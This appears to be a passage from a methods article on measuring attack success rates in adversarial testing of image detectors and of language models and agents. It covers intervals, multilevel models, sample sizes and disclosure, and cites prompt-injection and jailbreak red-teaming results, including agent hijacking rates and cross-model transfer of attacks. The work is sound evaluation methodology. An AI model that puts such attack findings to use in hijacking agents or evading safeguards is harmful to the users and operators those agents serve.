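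$$\text{estimate}_g = w_g\,\hat p_g + (1-w_g)\,\mu, \qquad w_g = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n_g}$$

Suppose the average ASR is 50%, the true rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, and $\sigma^2$ is 0.25. Here is what happens to a class with a measured rate of 80%:

| Images in the class | Weight on its own rate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29% | 59% |
| 50 | 67% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 79% |

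A class with a measured rate of 80% from ten images probably has a lower true rate and scored high by chance, because classes with lower rates are far more common. The model estimates $\tau$ from the data. If the measured rates differ no more than expected by chance, $\tau$ is estimated to be near zero and all the estimated rates move close to the average.

The UK AI Security Institute recommends this approach for AI tests generally. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) argue that averaging results before the analysis discards the structure of the data, in which repeats are grouped by question, questions by topic, and topics by broader domain. They recommend fitting a Bayesian multilevel model to the individual results, which also works with fewer than 20 results per group. The model uses log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, which keeps every estimate between 0% and 100%.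 The tester must also state prior assumptions, check that they imply sensible data, confirm that the fitting procedure has converged, and compare models by how well they should predict new data.

The worked example from Luettgau and colleagues shows how much those assumptions matter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. Pooling the questions weights each one equally and gives 78%, while the model weights the two domains equally and puts the overall score halfway between them, near 66%. Luettgau and colleagues say that the pooled figure overestimates performance, but it is more accurate to say that it measures something different. The tester has to choose which weighting to use, because a statistical model can't determine that.

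The example also assumes in advance that the domains' log-odds differ very little, with a typical spread of around 0.1, but the measured domains each lie about 0.9 from their midpoint. With thousands of questions, the data outweigh this assumption. With ten attempts per class, the assumption would pull the estimates for truly different classes together. This is dangerous in security testing, where the most vulnerable class may be the one that matters. A tester should publish the raw count for each class next to the adjusted rate.

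The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* software applies these models to logs from Inspect, the institute's testing program. The HiBayES documentation says to use the software only after exploring the data and understanding the candidate model.

NIST is less prescriptive. It asks evaluators to state which kind of accuracy they are estimating and disclose their assumptions, and it presents multilevel models as one promising tool. In its analysis of 22 language models on three benchmarks, the multilevel model gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simple averaging, but with narrower intervals. The multilevel model requires more assumptions, though evaluators can check some of them against the data.

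The models also divide the variance into a part between questions and a part within them. A set of language models averaged roughly 83% on two groups of tasks, puzzles about small tables and puzzles about logical validity. On the table puzzles, their answers to the same question were more consistent and the questions differed more from one another.

Testing many classes also produces false alarms. If 20 classes all have the average ASR and a tester checks each one at the 5% level, the chance of at least one "significant" difference is 64% when the checks are independent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% level by the number of comparisons. For 20 comparisons, this makes each interval about one and a half times as wide.

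Holm's method gives the same protection and finds more real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. *PACE* specifies it for comparisons within one family. Both methods are stricter than necessary when comparisons share the same inputs, and the number of comparisons grows fast. In Arawjo's example, eight models with five prompts each give 780 possible pairs. For such cases, Arawjo prefers the Romano-Wolf procedure, which uses the correlation between comparisons and needs at least 30 items.

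Luettgau and colleagues say that a multilevel model needs no such correction because it estimates everything at once. The model pulls its estimates for extreme classes towards the average, which prevents many false alarms, but only if it estimates the spread between classes well. They also treat two models as equivalent if one's interval lies wholly inside the other's, which is a poor rule for small tests. Two attacks that each succeed in 5 of 10 tries have identical Wilson intervals, from 24% to 76%, but their true rates could still be far apart. To show that two attacks are equally strong, a tester should decide beforehand the largest difference that would be negligible, then check that the whole interval for the difference lies within that margin in either direction.

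### What published intervals leave out

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) reports Wilson intervals for image attacks on models that take both pictures and text, with 100 trials per model. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best version of its attack, VISTA, had an ASR of 70.0%, with an interval from 60.4% to 78.1%. Two earlier attacks reached 20.0% (13.3% to 28.9%) and 9.0% (4.8% to 16.2%). Sampling error can't explain gaps that large. Against Gemini-3.5-Flash, VISTA led one of the earlier attacks by only 85.0% to 84.0%, and the paper rightly warns against reading much into that difference. If all the attacks used the same 100 images, McNemar's test would have been a better way to compare them.

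The paper adds that its intervals don't measure variation between resampled test sets. They would if the 100 images were a random sample from a larger collection, as the Wilson formula assumes. For hand-picked images, it is hard to say which population the interval describes.

*PACE* gives a Wilson interval for its test against an adaptive attacker, but states that its tables include no measure of how well its judge agrees with other verdicts. A Wilson interval assumes that successes were counted correctly, so the true rate can fall outside it when the judge makes errors. Suppose a judge recognises 95% of real successes and wrongly counts 5% of failures as successes. If it reports 9 successes in 100, the corrected rate from the previous section is 4.4%, which is below the Wilson interval of 4.8% to 16.2%.

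Comparisons based on raw judge scores can be wrong even when the judge agrees closely with people. For scores on a scale of 1 to 5, Arawjo found that the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist was often greatest when the usual agreement measures were between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers call almost perfect. For pass-or-fail verdicts, better agreement lowered the risk but didn't remove it. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* proposes a framework for estimating the judge's reliability and answering the main research question in the same analysis.

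Error bars also commonly ignore the correlation between related prompts. *The Great Pretender* computes its Wilson intervals by treating the five seeds for each prompt as independent trials. If the five results for a prompt had a correlation of 0.5, the design effect would be 3 and the intervals should be 1.7 times as wide.

Different prompts can also be near-copies of each other. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) converted each prompt into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning and found clusters of similar prompts in every benchmark they examined. These included HarmBench, a list of harmful requests, and the attack prompts in garak, a program that scans language models for weaknesses. By their estimate, the usual methods overstate the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. At a factor of 5.6, 100 requests give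 about as much information as 18 independent ones, and the interval for an ASR of 20% widens from 13%–29% to 8%–43%.

Their own remedy doesn't produce intervals like that. It groups similar prompts, assumes one success rate per group, and weights all groups equally. For one set of garak attacks on the small model Mamba-2.8B, it changed the estimate from 31% (interval 22% to 40%) to 26% (interval 24% to 28%). The interval became much narrower, even though fewer independent prompts should mean more uncertainty about new ones. This happened because the remedy averages over the groups already in the benchmark and makes no allowance for drawing others, so its interval suits a tester who cares only about those kinds of attack.

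A tester who wants the error bar to cover new kinds of request can bootstrap whole groups of similar requests. To include the judge's errors, the tester should also resample the human-labelled answers in each round, recalculate the judge's two error rates and use them to correct the ASR. For ASR@K, the tester has to make this correction before combining the attempts.

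## How many trials to run and what to disclose

A tester can work out how large a test should be before running it. For a margin of error $h$ at 95% confidence, with one attempt on each independent input, the textbook interval implies a sample size of

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{h^2}$$

The true rate $p$ is unknown at this stage, but 50% is the worst case. The last column of the table is for inputs in groups of ten, such as ten frames from each scene, with a correlation of 0.3 within groups.

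| Margin of error | Independent inputs | Inputs in groups of ten |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 96 | 360 |
| ±5 points | 384 | 1,420 |
| ±3 points | 1,067 | 3,950 |
| ±1 point | 9,604 | 35,500 |

If the tester expects a rate near 10%, 384 independent inputs are enough to estimate it to within ±3 points. Each separately reported rate needs its own sample, so estimating the rate at each of ten distances to within ±5 points would take 3,840 inputs.

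### Telling two attacks apart

Comparisons need larger samples. Suppose one attack succeeds on 50% of inputs and another on 55%, and the tester wants an 80% chance of finding a significant difference at the 5% level. This chance is the test's power. With separate inputs for each attack, the number needed per attack is about

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{0.25 + 0.25}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}570$$

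The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, the 0.84 from the 80% power, and each 0.25 is the variance of a single result when the success rate is near 50%. Detecting a 10-point difference takes a quarter as many inputs, about 390 per attack.

Running both attacks on the same inputs reduces the number needed. If exactly one attack succeeds on a share $D$ of the inputs, the 0.25 + 0.25 becomes $D - 0.05^2$.

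| Inputs on which exactly one attack succeeds | Inputs needed |
|---|---|
| 50% (agreement no better than chance) | 1,560 |
| 20% | 620 |
| 10% | 310 |
| 5% (the weaker attack never wins) | 150 |

Even in the top row, the tester needs 1,560 inputs in total instead of 3,140. A trial run of both attacks on 100 inputs gives a rough value for $D$.

### Splitting a fixed budget

The best use of the next trial depends on the question.

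| What the tester wants to know | Where to spend the next trial |
|---|---|
| The average rate for inputs of this kind | A new input |
| The success rate on one particular input | Another attempt on that input |
| Whether an attack that usually fails on an input ever succeeds | Many more attempts on that input |
| The rate in other places or on other days | A new scene, not another frame |
| The effect of distance or light | The same inputs under every condition |

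If an attack works on a request once in 1,000 tries, the tester needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work. If all $n$ attempts fail, the tester can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about $3/n$. But if the attack always works on one request in 1,000 and never on the others, repeating the same request doesn't help, and the tester has to try more requests.

New inputs often cost more than repeats. Let $C$ be the cost of preparing a new input and $c$ the cost of one attempt. The number of attempts per input that gives the smallest standard error for the money is

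$$k = \sqrt{\frac{C}{c} \times \frac{E[p_i(1-p_i)]}{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}}$$

In the earlier population, where half the inputs have $p$ = 0.9 and half have $p$ = 0.1, the second fraction is 0.09/0.16. If a new input costs as much as an attempt, $k$ is 0.75, so the tester should try each input once. If each input is a printed object that costs 20 times as much as an attempt, $k$ is 3.4, so about three attempts on each input are right.

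It is usually best to run the same number of trials in each condition. Suppose a tester has 1,000 trials to split between two conditions that count equally in the average, with attack success rates of 50% and 5%. Giving the 50% condition 700 trials instead of 500, because its results vary more, lowers the standard error of the average only from 1.22 percentage points to 1.14, and it leaves fewer trials for estimating the 5% rate.

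### A patch test with 1,000 photographs

Suppose a tester wants to know how often one printed patch hides a person from a detector on a city's street corners. The numbers in this plan are invented. The tester has chosen six camera positions, one from the front and one from 30° to the side at each of 3, 6 and 9 metres.

The pilot uses 100 photographs, ten at each of ten randomly chosen corners. The patch hides the person in 9, 8, 8, 7, 6, 5, 3, 2, 1 and 1 of the ten. The correlation within corners follows in three steps:

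1. Pair up the photographs from each corner in every possible way. Of the 450 pairs, 166 (36.9%) contain one success and one failure.
2. Halve that share to get the variance within corners, 0.184.
3. Compare it with the total variance at a 50% rate, 0.25. The correlation is 1 − 0.184/0.25 = 0.26.

Analysis of variance, which allows for the small number of corners, gives an estimate of 0.29, so the tester plans with 0.3. The estimate is rough because it comes from only ten corners, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6.

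The other 900 photographs have to include comparisons. At each position, the tester photographs the person with the patch, with a random-noise patch and with no patch, in random order so that changing light doesn't favour one of them. This leaves 300 photographs of the patch itself. Travelling to a new corner and setting up takes 45 minutes, and the three photographs at each position take three minutes.

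| Corners | Patch photographs per corner | Standard error, correlation 0.3 | Standard error, correlation 0.6 | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 9.0 points | 12.4 points | 23 |
| 25 | 12 | 6.0 points | 8.0 points | 34 |
| 50 | 6 | 4.6 points | 5.8 points | 53 |
| 150 | 2 | 3.3 points | 3.7 points | 128 |

If the number of photographs were the only limit, 150 corners would be best. When time matters too, the cost formula applies, with $(1-r)/r$ as the second fraction. The result is √(15 × 0.7/0.3), or 5.9 photographs per corner, so the tester visits 50 corners and uses all six positions at each. The margin of error is about ±9 points overall and ±14 for a single position. The overall margin is slightly wider than necessary because every corner has the same mix of positions.

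The result would describe only this patch. To learn about the method that produced it, the tester should print several patches, say five, and use each at ten corners. The average would then also depend on which five patches the method happened to produce.

### Test sizes and error bars in published work

In 2021, Ozbulak and colleagues grouped ImageNet attack studies by number of source images, and 1,000 seemed to be the most common choice. Many recent tests are smaller. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), which covers patches on traffic signs, used 265 images from 53 classes, an average of five per class. For language models, *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (Machado, Macedo and colleagues, 2025) used the 520 harmful requests in the AdvBench list. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) used 100 requests covering seven kinds of harm, and *Analysis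 of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) used 73 jailbreak prompts per model. Nguyen and colleagues used 50 requests and say they do not claim statistical significance for the differences they found.

The next table shows what tests of these sizes can detect if inputs are independent, success rates are near 50%, and each attack is tested on a separate set of inputs.

| Source | Inputs | Margin of error | Difference detectable with 80% power |
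|---|---|---|---|
| Common choice in Ozbulak and colleagues' count | 1,000 | ±3 points | 6 points |
| Machado and colleagues | 520 | ±4 points | 9 points |
| *The Outline of Deception* | 265 | ±6 points | 12 points |
| *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* | 100 | ±10 points | 20 points |
| *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* | 73 | ±11 points | 23 points |
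| Nguyen and colleagues | 50 | ±14 points | 28 points |

Few papers report this uncertainty. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In addition, only 17.1% drew any of their test items at random, so even a correct error bar may not apply to other items. These shares are approximate because reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately. The review covered benchmarks of all kinds, not just attack tests.

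Machado and colleagues looked at 40 papers on language-model safety and found that 10% used statistical methods to analyse the attack success rate. They counted measures such as precision and F1 as statistical methods. These summarise accuracy but give no margin of error, so the share of papers with error bars is probably lower. Comparable counts for image attacks are hard to find. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026) judged most of its 32 studies reproducible, but its criteria were code, implementation details and transparency, which a study can meet without reporting error bars.

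NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, rejects submissions that lack its checklist. In the 2026 checklist, the conference asks for error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests, at least for the main claims. Authors should state what varies between repeats, how they calculated the error bars, and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. They may instead answer "no" with a reason, such as the amount of computing required, and this is generally not grounds for rejection.

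The checklist lets researchers choose what to vary between repeated runs. Its 2021 example was repeating an experiment with different random seeds. Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, considers this a reasonable check for unstable results but objects to the broader statistical demands that followed from 2023. However, an error bar over seeds leaves out the variation between images, so researchers can satisfy the checklist with an error bar that is far too narrow for claims about other images.

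### Developers and government evaluators

Developers now often state the number of attempts, and the counts in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 let readers estimate the uncertainty. In the computer-use test, attacks succeeded in one of 14 scenarios. Even with 2,800 attempts, the Wilson interval for the share of similar scenarios in which attacks would succeed is 1% to 31%.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, also compares single and repeated attempts in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025. Testers tried prompt injections on an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the average ASR over five malicious tasks rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. CAISI recommends reporting each task separately, because sending a harmless email and stealing a user's files differ in both success rate and damage.

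Official guidance covers ordinary benchmarks better than attacks. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft that NIST released for comment in January 2026. The draft covers automated benchmarks, and CAISI expects to write guidelines for other kinds of test later. In July 2026, government evaluators from ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the UK and the US, issued *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It advises evaluators to balance the number of items and trials against their budget, and to check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. Adversarial testing is outside its scope.

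### What to disclose

An attack test should come with the following details:

- The collection of inputs, the rule for choosing from it, and any exclusions. An interval applies to other inputs only if the sample represents them. Testers should also say which inputs they used to develop the attack. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on a random subset of tasks and tested them on the others, where the ASR rose from 11% for the best older attack to 81%. Because the new attacks worked on tasks outside the development set, overfitting to those tasks can't explain the rise.
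- Counts of all inputs, those correct before the attack, successes, and inputs with no result. In *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, 20 of the 73 prompts timed out on the model Gemma 3 1B and 49 succeeded. The ASR is 92% of completed prompts but 67% of all prompts.
- Results for each condition, and for fine and coarse labels where both make sense. Readers can then calculate an average for their own mix of conditions and decide which mistakes matter to them.
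- Attempts per input, the rule for combining them, and the stopping rule. If a tester compares two equally strong attacks after every 200 of 1,000 images and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%.
- Every variant of the attack, with its own rate. Suppose three prompt templates succeed on 30, 35 and 40 of 100 requests. Together they might succeed on only 40 requests or on all 100. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* recommends reporting the best rate, the average rate and the share of requests on which any variant succeeds. This adds little cost, since anyone who reports the best variant has already run the others.
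- The model version, settings and full prompt. Machado and colleagues switched a safety instruction and a suggested opening for the answer on and off, and found that even small changes to the prompt could significantly change the ASR.
- The random seeds, and whether they affected the attack, the model's answers or its training. Otherwise readers can't tell which kind of variation a "±" includes.
- The judge's version and instructions, with its error rates for each model and attack. A judge can be equally accurate on two models and still make one look safer.
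- The unit resampled, the number of units, and the interval method. An interval from 300 independent photographs and one from 50 street corners mean different things, even if both tests used 300 photographs.
- A file with one row per attempt, giving the input, its cluster, the condition, the seed, the result before the attack and the verdict after it. Others can use it to pair attacks, change the label level or correct the error bar. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published definitions of ASR were often ambiguous and that the code often omitted the calculation. They ran their own experiments because the available logs weren't detailed enough.

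Here is how the results of the patch test might read, again with invented numbers:

> The detector missed the person in 156 of 300 photographs with the patch (52%, 95% interval 43% to 61%), 45 with random noise (15%) and 24 with no patch (8%). The patch caused 37 percentage points more misses than noise. Of the 276 views in which the detector found the person without a patch, it missed the person with the patch in 135 (49%). Misses with the patch fell from 68 of 100 at 3 metres to 52 at 6 metres and 36 at 9 metres, while misses without a patch rose from 2 to 6 to 16. In 11 of the 156 misses, the detector drew a box around the person but gave it another label. Each view had one attempt. The interval assumes that the 50 randomly chosen street corners are independent, and applies only to the one printed patch and one trained detector tested. Two people checked the scoring program on 100 photographs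 and disagreed with it on two. The published file lists the outcome of every photograph.

### Cost, single successes and dangerous inputs

A limited budget can justify a small test but not a missing error bar, because calculating one takes no new trials. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), which presents a defence against prompt injection, worked out success counts from its reported percentages and sample sizes, then calculated Clopper-Pearson intervals for all its main results. A tester who can't afford more scenes or retrained models can limit the claim to the scenes and model tested. Even a test with 20 inputs per attack can detect a gap of about 45 percentage points. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers it an open question whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice.

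One success can be enough for testers who only want to prove that a weakness exists. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this use of attacks and instead criticize comparisons of rates. The tester should still rule out an ordinary failure. In the invented patch test, the detector misses 8% of people who wear no patch, so a single photograph of a missed person proves little without a matching photograph in which the detector finds the same person.

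A single successful attack on each system also can't show which one is safer. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest with more than 250,000 attempts on 13 leading models. Attackers succeeded at least once against every model, but the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models.

Publishing successful inputs can help attackers. In the same competition, some kinds of attack worked across many models and scenarios, and attacks that succeeded against the more robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones. Publication can also spoil the test, because developers may train later models on the published inputs. The International Network recommends keeping questions or answers private for this reason.

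Testers can publish the outcomes without the dangerous inputs. A file that identifies each request by a number and lists its verdicts is enough to recalculate every rate and interval. Checking the judge or repeating the attack requires the full inputs and answers, so an independent evaluator should have access to them. The competition's organisers are sharing their data, including the participants' attack strategies, with CAISI. The methods for most image attacks on older public classifiers are already widely available, so withholding the images would protect little and make the results harder to check.
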